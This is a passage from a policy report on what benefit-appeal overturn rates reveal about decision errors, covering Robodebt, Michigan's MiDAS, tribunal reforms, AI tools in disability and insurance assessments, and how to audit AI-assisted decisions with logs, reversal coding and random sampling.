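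An official watching the overturn rate would therefore have seen nothing unusual about an unlawful scheme. Human Services made the problem look even smaller by changing the denominator. In SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, a spokeswoman said that the debts set aside were less than 0.1% of completed reviews that had found a debt. Calculating the rate this way, as DWP did to get its 3% for PIP, counts every decision nobody appealed as correct.

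The Senate figures do not include the tribunal's reasons, so they do not show why nearly two-thirds of the appeals failed if averaging was unlawful. Some appellants' payslips may have shown that they owed money, making the average irrelevant. Some tribunal members also accepted averaging. The Canberra Times reports the Royal Commission's finding that, in the 114 or so decisions accepting it, members did not consider the statutory provisions and legal principles relevant to whether it was lawful.

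Of the 545 decisions in the Royal Commission's count, 431 (79%) questioned averaging. This is better evidence about the rule than the 36%, because the count sorts decisions by the tribunal member's view of the calculation. However, it is not an overturn rate for the period when the scheme was running, because the count continues to 2022, well after the government had given up averaging.

### When one reversal is enough

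In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the averaging method itself. By then, averaged debts had affected about 100,000 people. If Carney was right, all those debts were unsound, however many other appeals had failed. When a system applies the same calculation to everyone, the reasons for a reversal can therefore matter much more than the overturn rate.

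This works only if the reasoning is correct, and agreement among judges does not guarantee that. The Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing childcare rule for years. Human Services could not sensibly have abandoned a national scheme after every isolated defeat. The reasonable response to Carney's ruling was to get an authoritative answer quickly, by appealing or asking the Solicitor-General, and to stop raising averaged debts in the meantime.

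An agency also has to be able to find the other affected cases. Human Services had not tagged Robodebt cases in its records. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes how officials had to search debt files by hand for runs of stable fortnightly wages, which suggested that the figures were averages. The work took so long that nobody attempted it for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people challenged a Robodebt inside Centrelink, lost and gave up. A single field recording how Centrelink had calculated each debt would have avoided the problem.

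Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. With so few appeals, bounds of the kind calculated earlier are almost useless. The scheme raised 794,000 debts, so the 431 decisions against the government show only that at least 0.05% were unsound, and the 114 in its favour show only that at most about 99.99% were. The true share of legally unfounded debts was close to the upper bound, but only the reasons given in the decisions indicated this.

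### How the rulings stayed out of sight

Robodebt appeals went first to the tribunal's private tier, which did not publish its decisions. A successful applicant and the department received the reasons, but later applicants could not find or cite them, and other tribunal members might not have known of them.

Before ruling, Carney used a legal power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It sent written submissions that skipped two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. After losing, it concluded it had no grounds to challenge the decision. Kyrou says that, as part of the government's duty to litigate fairly, the department should have told the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not.

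The ruling did not circulate widely inside Human Services. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, told the Royal Commission that she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney ruled the same way four more times in 2017 and learned in September that he would not get another term. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this decision was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

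An appeal by the government would have taken the question to the tribunal's public tier. Under the two departments' arrangements, Human Services should have referred decisions with significant legal implications to Social Services, which could then consider appealing. Carney counts about 210 first-tier rulings against the scheme's legality, and the government appealed none of them.

Advice from May 2018 helps explain why. A departmental lawyer recommended against challenging one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. This made financial sense. If one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, the department could lose every appeal and still keep 99.95% of its debts, while a single public defeat could cost it all of them.

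The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, might also have stopped the scheme, but reported in April 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report against their critics. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, while staff there were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but said there was too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

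One tribunal ruling led Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was lawful. The ruling, made in mid-2018, relied on an article Carney had published after leaving the tribunal. In August the firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

In 2019 two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court, first in *Masterton* and then in *Amato*. In *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the proceedings before the judge could rule on averaging.

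Most of the scheme's reviews took place after the early warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 in the later phases. Not every review led to a debt, but about four-fifths of the reviews took place when the department running the scheme had, or would soon have, a well-reasoned ruling against the method.

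### Savings targets and repayments

The government announced the scheme in its 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from matching wages, with 866,857 possible overpayments to review. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way Centrelink assessed income would not change.

From September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. According to extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the Royal Commission found that decision-makers measured success by savings and the number of completed reviews. Reports to the minister in 2016 praised the record number of reviews and left out staff concerns.

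Robodebt is much stronger evidence of misalignment than anything in the PIP figures. The calculation could err only against the recipient, the savings target gave officials a reason to keep using it, and they had legal advice that it might be unlawful. The Royal Commission established these facts from internal emails, Cabinet papers and sworn testimony, not from appeal statistics.

The scheme never reached its savings target. In 2020 the government cancelled averaged debts worth A$1.751 billion, which included refunds of A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the cost at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. That settlement added A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved it in June 2026.

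### Michigan's fraud system

The US state of Michigan had a similar failure, but it re-examined its decisions, which produced an error rate. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with employers' and could generate fraud accusations without staff reviewing the case. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

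In 2017 the agency reported that 85% of 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The overall error rate was about 70%. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although staff may have handled different kinds of case, and their error rate was still high. A wrong finding here means that there was no fraud, but some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake.

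The review covered cases whether or not the claimant had appealed. This mattered because many people had missed their chance to appeal. The agency often sent notices to online accounts that claimants had stopped using. Some learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed.

### New duties for the Australian tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Kyrou, who became its president, described five changes intended to prevent another Robodebt:

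- The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in the tribunal's cases, and the annual report to parliament must summarise what the tribunal did about them.
- A new Guidance and Appeals Panel, which includes the president or a deputy president, can decide cases that raise important issues. Other members who are not judges must take its guidance decisions into account in similar cases.
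- The tribunal must publish any decision that the president considers to contain a significant conclusion of law or to have significant implications for policy or administration.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The Administrative Review Council, which the government had defunded in 2015, can again investigate systemic problems.

Kyrou would like to think that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. A senior member could have reported Carney's ruling to the president, who could have sent the next averaging case to the panel and published the result. But Kyrou accepts that the department could have avoided a panel decision. An agency that fears a ruling can concede the individual case first, as Human Services tried to do in *Masterton*.

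The Royal Commission also recommended that departments set up systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. This addresses a separate weakness, since a published ruling has little effect if the people running the scheme do not read it. The government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do too little about systemic harm. When the tribunal refers a problem to an agency, the agency must report within three months on what it has done, but nothing guarantees that it will fix the problem. Publication depends on the president's judgement, and second-tier social security hearings, which used to be public, now take place in private. The reforms also do nothing to reduce the pressure for budget savings.

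Carney's most serious objection is that the tribunal can act only on cases that reach it, and few do. During Robodebt, people had to go through two internal reviews before they could appeal, and officials sometimes avoided making the formal decision that would have allowed an appeal. Speed makes this worse, because at 20,000 notices a week, a tribunal that took six months to identify the fault would do so after about 520,000 notices. Carney therefore wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. Carney is not a neutral observer, having made the ruling that the department ignored, but the low number of appeals supports the argument.

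### The reforms' record to 2026

Kyrou issued the first notice of a systemic problem in December 2024, two months after the new tribunal opened. It concerned people whose pay period overlapped two Centrelink fortnights. The agency's computers had divided their wages between the fortnights incorrectly, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The mistakes were usually small, but they added up over long periods.

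Social Services had already paused recovery of the affected debts after a ruling by a senior panel of the old tribunal. In March 2025 the Administrative Review Council decided not to hold an inquiry. Parliament later passed retrospective legislation and set up a compensation scheme.

The courts disagreed with the tribunal panel about how to correct the calculation, and the High Court settled the question only in 2026. Even a careful ruling by senior members can therefore be reliable evidence that something is wrong without reliably establishing the right answer.

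Carney says that the tribunal passed this first test "with flying colours". However, the Ombudsman had published a report on the same problem in August 2023, so it was not a hard test of detection. The new system passed on a known fault quickly, which the old one failed to do with averaging, but it has not yet been shown to find unknown faults.

The tribunal used to publish very few decisions and now publishes more. By the end of July 2025 it had published 55 first-tier and 49 second-tier social security decisions. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June, so it had published roughly one in 40. That might be enough if the unpublished decisions raised no important issues, but outsiders cannot read them to check.

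No tribunal case exposed another automated error. In April 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who had not met certain requirements. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not update its system, which kept cancelling payments as if this were mandatory. The department recognised the problem itself, but then took ten months to pause the cancellations.

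## AI in benefit assessments and the right to challenge it

Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed formulas to wage records. Benefit agencies now also use software that scores claims, searches medical files and writes text, although officials still make most disability decisions. The appeal statistics cited so far do not identify which decisions involved software, so they cannot show whether AI is making assessments better or worse.

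### Software at DWP

In July 2025 Andrew Western, a DWP minister, told Parliament that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in deciding or refusing a payment (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). He had said in an earlier answer that DWP was working with machine learning, generative AI and large language models (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). In February 2026 he said the aim was to help staff get more decisions right first time (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

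The assurance about human judgement is more limited than it seems. A case manager who read an AI summary instead of 40 pages of medical letters would still make the decision, but could not weigh facts the summary left out.

DWP's most disputed model scores Universal Credit claims for possible fraud, and staff then investigate. A fairness analysis that DWP released in 2024 found that the model picked out some groups more than others, including groups defined by age, disability and nationality. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee calling on departments to be open about their use of machine learning.

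PIP assessment companies still mostly use their own IT. DWP began testing a replacement, the Health Assessment Service, with one company in March 2025, according to the UK government's *Health and disability*. Once every company uses the same system, DWP could record in each file which software the assessor used to help write the report.

Some changes in PIP decision-making do not involve AI. In March 2026 DWP began testing a new approach in postcodes that account for about 1% of PIP assessments, and in June it expanded the test to about 4%, or roughly 2,800 to 3,300 people a month. Although Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) files one of the answers about the test under that heading, the minister called the test an "operational change" meant to free up the companies' capacity and improve decisions. In October DWP said it had not yet assessed the effect on reconsiderations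 and appeals, but was preparing to expand the test in 2027 if the evidence supported it. If overturn rates then change, people could easily mistake the effect of this reorganisation for an effect of AI.

### Disability claims in the Netherlands and the United States

UWV staff still assess each WIA claim. The agency has a statistical model that estimates an unemployed person's chance of finding work, but it helps staff decide whom to support and does not determine disability benefits.

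The US Social Security Administration uses software at several stages of a disability claim. One model picks out new claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them sooner. Another tool, IMAGEN, searches medical records for evidence relevant to the agency's criteria, and a third, Insight, checks draft decisions for inconsistencies and possible mistakes. The Department of Veterans Affairs has automatically gathered medical evidence for some claims since 2021, starting with high blood pressure. Staff at both agencies make the final decision.

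Even if these agencies published separate appeal outcomes for cases with and without AI, a simple comparison could mislead. The model that speeds up strong claims selects people who will mostly get an award and have no reason to appeal. The few who do appeal will be unusual, so their success rate will be weak evidence about the model.

### Calculated support budgets in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care, equipment and home modifications. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported on an internal briefing that said a computer program would generate participants' plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them.

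The government has since delayed the change. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), adults will begin moving to the new system in April 2027, and the transition should finish by December 2030. An accredited assessor will interview each participant using a questionnaire based on I-CAN, an existing measure of support needs. It covers 12 areas of life, such as mobility and communication, and records how often the person needs help and how much. The assessor will add information about the person's home and family and, where necessary, some of 23 more specialised assessments. Finally, the assessor will check the information with the participant.

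Rules will then translate the answers into 18 categories of support and calculate a budget. The budget for help at home, for example, is based on the hours needed and their hourly cost. An official called a delegate will check that the assessment report is complete and follows the rules, and review the budget before approving the plan. This should catch a missing section, but probably not a plausible answer that understates how much help someone needs.

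The agency that runs the scheme has said I-CAN is not an automated system, because trained people conduct the assessments. In a University of Technology Sydney submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) disagree, arguing that a person's involvement makes a system less automated "only if the human has real power over the outcome".

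Australia already uses a tool to set funding for older people's care, and assessors must accept its results. By March 2026, people had made 834 requests for a review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool. The requests show dissatisfaction, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate without the number of assessments and the outcomes of the reviews.

### What a tribunal could change in an NDIS plan

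Guardian Australia also reported that the Administrative Review Tribunal would lose the power to change a participant's plan or restore funding. Brennan and colleagues likewise expect that it could only order another assessment. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing writes in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) that the tribunal will still decide in place of the original decision-maker, under the same rules and with the same powers.

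The two accounts are compatible. If the delegate has little freedom to depart from the calculated budget, so does a tribunal with the same powers. What the tribunal can do depends on where the fault is.

| Fault | What the tribunal can do |
| --- | --- |
| The assessment understates the person's needs | Arrange a replacement for all or part of it |
| The delegate misapplied the budget rules | Find the mistake and apply the rules correctly |
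| The rules provide too little for the person's level of need | Apply the same rules and reach the same amount |

Suppose a participant needs 14 hours of help a week. If the assessor records only half of his difficulties, he can ask for a replacement assessment. But if the assessor records everything correctly and the rules fund only ten hours for people at his level of need, his appeal will fail. The law allows this gap. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the amount set for a level of need may be more or less than the support actually costs, and the rules may also cap the amount.

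Robodebt's averaging contradicted the Social Security Act, so a tribunal could reject it. A budget formula written into the NDIS rules is itself law, so a tribunal would have to apply it unless a court found that it went beyond what the NDIS Act permits. If the formula systematically gives too little to people with a particular condition, the tribunal's overturn rate could stay low however many of them appeal. This would be a harsh rule correctly applied, and the evidence against it would have to come from comparing budgets with what people need.

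Replacement assessments also make it harder to say what counts as a successful appeal. A new assessment may raise the person's assessed needs, lower them or leave them unchanged. If the tribunal counts every order for a new assessment as a win, its overturn rate will include people who gain nothing, as a Dutch court's rate does. The risk of a lower assessment may deter people with good cases from appealing.

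### Automated payments under the new NDIS law

The National Disability Insurance Agency's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026) reports that on 19 August 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law letting the agency's head use computer programs to make some decisions outright. This power applies mainly to payment claims, of which the agency processes over 660,000 a day, and to sorting supports into groups. The minister can add other kinds of decisions later, but Parliament can veto them. The initial list leaves out the new budget calculations because the government had not decided how far to automate them.

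For decisions that involve judgement, the agency's head must publish a decision tree. If a claim fits circumstances specified in advance, the program approves or rejects it. A person decides any other claim. For example, the program could approve a routine claim for equipment if the item is on an agreed list, costs less than a set limit and fits the participant's plan. When the law already requires a notice of the decision, the notice must state that a computer made it. Existing rights to merits review still apply.

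Brennan and colleagues objected that an earlier version of the bill let programs exercise discretion, which they believe no Australian law had explicitly done before. They also objected that only the agency's head could replace a program's decision with a better one. They expected this to create a bottleneck in which small mistakes would go uncorrected and systemic ones would be easier to miss. The revised memorandum partly addresses these objections by limiting programs to deciding cases that fit objective criteria, but it still allows only the agency's head to replace a program's decision.

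Some of the safeguards are weak. An automated decision remains valid even if the agency fails to tell the person that a computer made it, or to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program follows the law, though the person can still ask a court to review it. The law generally does not require special authorisation for software that only recommends a decision to an official, so the notice requirement may not cover a budget that a program calculates and a delegate approves.

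The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated decision that its head found to be wrong and the kinds that its head replaced. This could alert outsiders to a fault like Robodebt's averaging, but the law doesn't require the agency to report how many mistakes of each kind it made, so an entry such as "claims rejected as late" could cover three cases or 30,000.

### What AI-written records leave out

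Language models are less predictable than decision trees. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether they describe men and women differently. Rickman took the care notes of 617 people from a London council, swapped the gender in each record, and had the models summarise both versions, which produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often when describing men's needs. In one example, it described an 84-year-old as having a complex medical history and poor mobility in the male version, but as independent despite her limitations in the female version. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

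A difference of this kind could mean a PIP claimant scores fewer points. The study measured the wording of summaries and did not test whether officials awarded less care because of it. Both models date from 2024, and Google has said it expects later versions of Gemma to do better. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 is a reason to test whichever model an agency uses.

Omissions appear to be more common than inventions. Asgari and colleagues (2025), many of whom worked for a company that makes AI note-taking software, had doctors check 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. The doctors found invented content in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.5%) and judged 84 of these inventions serious. The model had also left out relevant content from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%), and 286 of these omissions were serious. If PIP reports followed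 the same pattern, the errors would tend to favour refusal, because a difficulty missing from the report earns no points.

Speech recognition can introduce mistakes before a language model processes the text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's transcription software on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often for speakers with aphasia, who pause for longer. When the researchers reran the affected recordings in late 2023, most of the invented text no longer appeared. An average accuracy figure would still hide a problem that mainly affects people whose disability changes how they speak.

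Social workers have described similar faults. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). Many valued the time AI transcription saved, but some had found serious mistakes, including a record that wrongly suggested a person had thought about suicide. The interviews show that such errors happen in real casework, but they don't show how often.

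### Repeated mistakes and stored recordings

A human assessor who habitually leaves out pain and recovery time affects only their own reports, but software can repeat the same omission across a whole country. If a tool dropped a decisive detail from 1% of the DWP's roughly 2 million assessments a year, it would affect about 20,000 people. Their appeals would go to different panels, and each would see only one bad report.

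Fluent writing makes these mistakes harder to notice. A report that a person writes in a hurry may contain gaps or contradictions that prompt a case manager to ask questions, whereas a language model can turn incomplete notes into an account that reads smoothly. If Ruth said she could walk to the shop but had to sit for an hour afterwards, the summary "Ruth walks to her local shop independently" would read well but leave out her need to rest.

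On the other hand, software is easier to test than a person. Researchers can change one detail in a record and run it again, as Rickman did, but they cannot ask an assessor to interview the same claimant twice without remembering the first interview. A stored transcript also lets a checker trace each statement in the report to the claimant's words. Looking for omissions takes more work, because the checker has to read the whole transcript and judge which missing details mattered.

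Checking the transcript requires the recording, which should now usually exist in Britain. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Health assessments audio recordings* (2013), last updated in June 2026, recording is standard for all telephone and face-to-face health assessments. Claimants can opt out or obtain a copy. Assessments based only on documents have no recording, so checking an AI summary of one requires the original letters and forms.

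### How well people correct AI drafts

Agencies usually respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will review its work. A review helps only if the reviewer notices the mistakes, and experiments suggest that many do not.

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to reply to simulated patient messages using drafts written by AI. The researchers had planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They were handling short messages in their own field, and a PIP report is much longer. The sample was small, though, and doctors might take more care with real patients.

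Computer advice led people into errors before language models existed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of such advice, mostly in medicine, and found that people who received wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received none. Michigan's experience with MiDAS is consistent with this finding, since many of its fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

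Reviewers also need time to check AI-written records. Some of the social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute spent a few minutes on this, while others spent up to an hour. In Britain, the assessment contracts will influence how companies use the time AI saves. If software saves an assessor 20 minutes on a report, the assessor could spend them listening to the claimant or checking the draft. But DWP's payments for extra PIP assessments give companies a reason to fit in more assessments instead.

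### The 90% claim about nH Predict

The most prominent lawsuit over AI in health coverage concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares patients with earlier ones to predict how long they will need care after leaving hospital. In the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), the families of two patients who died allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and used it to override doctors and refuse care.

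That figure is an overturn rate. The complaint alleges that the insurer or federal administrative judges reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

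A 90% overturn rate is believable for this kind of care, since KFF reported that insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. The 0.2% appeal rate looks too low, because patients in the KFF figures appealed 18% of denials for these facilities. Neither rate measures the accuracy of nH Predict, because its prediction could be right for the average patient and the denial still wrong for someone who recovers slowly. To test the tool, researchers would need to compare its predictions with the care patients turned out to need, including patients who never appealed.

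Other evidence relates more directly to how UnitedHealth used the tool. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If this is true, staff had a strong reason not to correct its predictions. A US Senate subcommittee found in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong or how many the software caused. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides staff but does not make coverage decisions.

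The lawsuit may not settle how accurate the tool is. Hilton reports in *Minnesota judge* that the court dismissed the claims of negligence and unfair insurance practices but let the breach of contract claim continue. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore win by proving that software made those decisions, even if most of the denials were medically correct.

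The case could still produce useful evidence. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the families' requests for documents, wholly or partly, in six of seven categories. Some of the records go back nearly nine years. By August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) sets out the claim that members overpaid for their insurance because the company used nH Predict to deny care.

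### State rules on AI in insurance denials

Several American states now regulate how insurers use AI. In California, only a licensed clinician may decide that treatment is not medically necessary, and Texas restricts the use of automated systems to refuse care. A 2025 Maryland law requires insurers to state in their quarterly reports on denials whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software.

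Maryland's reports could make it possible to compare denials made with and without software, which other appeal figures do not allow. The comparison would need care because nearly every insurer uses some kind of software, so a "yes" could mean that a language model drafted the refusal or only that a program checked a billing code. Insurers may also use AI mainly for simple requests, whose denials are easier to defend.

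A 2025 survey by state insurance regulators found that 84% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine learning in some part of their business. This figure does not measure how the technology affects denials. Federal rules now require insurers to publish figures on approvals, denials and appeals, but those figures do not separate out decisions that involved AI.

State rules also largely do not apply to the plans in the nH Predict case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Federal guidance from 2024 allows these plans to use an algorithm, but they must consider each patient's circumstances and cannot end care solely because a predicted length of stay has passed.

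### Human review and explanations in UK law

UK social security law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for the computer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier under data protection law for organisations to take significant decisions entirely by machine, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive information such as health data, as PIP decisions do.

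These rights apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. A DWP case manager makes each PIP decision after an assessment, so claimants will rarely be able to rely on these rights, even if AI wrote most of the report. Claimants could dispute whether a case manager who approves nearly every draft within a minute is meaningfully involved.

The ordinary right of appeal is more useful to most claimants because it applies whether or not AI was involved. But winning an appeal does not entitle the claimant to know whether software caused the mistake. To find out, a claimant can request their personal data, including the recording and any stored transcript, and compare it with the report.

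### EU rights and the postponed AI Act

EU data protection law, which applies to UWV, is stricter about automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the rules could still apply to a benefit agency whose officials approve whatever a model recommends. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

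The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. These systems must keep automatic logs, and trained people must be able to override their outputs. The Act also provides for an explanation of AI's role in a decision. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027.

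The high-risk rules may not apply to some software used in assessments. The Act exempts certain systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. A transcription tool might be exempt, but a tool that summarises medical evidence is harder to classify because what it includes can determine the outcome of the claim.

Agencies may also delete the required logs before an appeal is heard. Under the AI Act, they must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. In Britain, where the Act does not apply, a social security appeal takes 37 weeks on average. If a Dutch case took as long and UWV kept its logs for only six months, the logs would be gone before the hearing.

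## How to audit AI-assisted assessments with appeals data

Appeal statistics rarely show which decisions involved software. Even if they did, they would give only a minimum for the number of errors. To find out whether a tool makes assessments better or worse, an agency also needs to record what the tool did in each case and the reason for each reversal, and to check the decisions nobody appealed.

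None of the benefit agencies discussed so far does all of this, but several parts have been in use for years. American unemployment offices re-examine random samples of refusals, and Swiss officials have tested an AI tool in a randomised trial. Other parts are still proposals.

### Recording what the software did

Suppose that AI transcribes Ruth's consultation and drafts her report, and a tribunal later learns that she needs an hour's rest after walking to the shop. To find out where that detail was lost, the agency would need to have kept:

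- the name and version of each tool, and the instructions it ran on
- the questionnaire, medical letters, recording and transcript
- the draft as it stood before anyone edited it
- every edit, and how long the assessor had the draft open
- the final report and the points the case manager gave

A case number should link this file to any reconsideration, lapsed appeal or hearing. The system should record the use of software automatically, because busy assessors will forget to tick a box. It should also keep the same kind of file for cases handled without software, for comparison.

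Auditors have to match every reversal to one decision in the group under study. This requirement comes from *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta about content moderation. To make the matching possible, a benefit agency must keep its logs until the last appeal has ended, which can take much longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act.

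Claimants need access to the file too. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts the barriers to challenging algorithmic decisions, and found that lack of access to evidence accounted for 74% of the cases it examined, while not knowing the reason for the decision accounted for only 7%. Being told that she got four points because she can walk 150 metres would not help Ruth much, but she could win her appeal by showing that the draft leaves out the hour's rest she mentions in the transcript.

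### Coding each reversal by the step that failed

None of DWP's reason codes refers to software. With the full file, a coder can also record the step at which the process failed.

| What the file shows about Ruth's rest | Step that failed |
| --- | --- |
| The assessor never asked about it | Interview |
| It is on the recording but not in the transcript | Transcription |
| It is in the transcript but not in the draft | AI drafting |
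| It is in the draft but not in the final report | Human editing |
| It is in the final report, but she still got four points | Decision |
| The assessor asked, and she said she needed no rest | None, because the evidence was new |

Often more than one step fails. If the AI draft omits relevant information and the assessor does not restore it, the coder should record both faults. American unemployment offices use an audit form with room for five errors per case, each with its cause, the party responsible and the point of detection.

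The coder should also separate false statements from omissions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), which sets out grounds for contesting a model's decision, distinguishes wrong information about a person from neglected evidence that would overturn the result. Engineers could catch a false statement, such as that Ruth walks without stopping, by checking each statement in the draft against the transcript. To catch a draft that leaves out her stops, they would have to search the transcript for details that should have been in the report.

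Coders should treat lapsed appeals and changed reconsiderations in the same way. Otherwise, the agency could keep software faults out of the data by conceding the affected cases early. Two people should code a share of the cases separately, and the agency should publish how often they agree. This work takes time. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), about AI for deciding e-commerce appeals, found that cases ending in a reversal needed an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for other cases. It compared only 27 cases, but benefit files are probably no simpler.

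### A random audit of refusals and awards

Coded reversals cover only people who appealed. To cover everyone else, the agency should sample decisions at random, drawing refusals and awards separately. Reviewers would get the questionnaire, the medical evidence and the recording, and score all 12 PIP activities before seeing the original report. They should not know whether the claimant got an award or appealed, or whether software wrote the report.

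The margin of error depends on the share of wrong decisions, *p*, and the number of files, *n*:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If reviewers find that 13% of 1,000 sampled refusals were wrong, the true share of all refusals that were wrong is probably between about 11% and 15%.

| Refusals re-examined | Margin of error if 13% are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | ±6.6 points |
| 250 | ±4.2 points |
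| 1,000 | ±2.1 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files. The total number of refusals hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which had people check 1,000 of 19,405 automatically classified research papers, corrected for the sample's share of the total, and this narrowed the margin by less than 3%. A bigger problem is that small groups have wide margins. If only 100 of the 1,000 claimants in the sample have epilepsy, the margin for them is nearly seven points, so the agency should draw extra files from groups it is worried about and weight the results.

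The United States has audited unemployment insurance this way for decades. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state investigates at least 360 to 480 randomly chosen payments a year. Since 2001, states have also investigated 150 denials a year of each of three types: too little past earnings, the reason for leaving the last job, and other conditions such as availability for work. *Workers Denied*, a 2025 brief from the National Employment Law Project, reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the previous ten years were improper.

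The national average hides large differences between states. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) reports that 17.7% of denials for insufficient earnings were wrong nationally in 2020, compared with 45% in New Mexico. With 150 cases per denial type, one state's result has a margin of error of five percentage points or more, so an audit can detect a failure as large as New Mexico's but not a small deterioration.

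The program also links its findings to appeals. It publishes one rate for all improper denials and an adjusted rate that excludes those the agency had already corrected or was correcting, and those in which an appeal found the claimant eligible. The difference between the two rates is the share of denials that were wrong but that the ordinary system corrected. DWP could calculate this share for PIP. If an appeals body reverses the American auditors' finding about a payment and they still disagree, they record that under a separate code.

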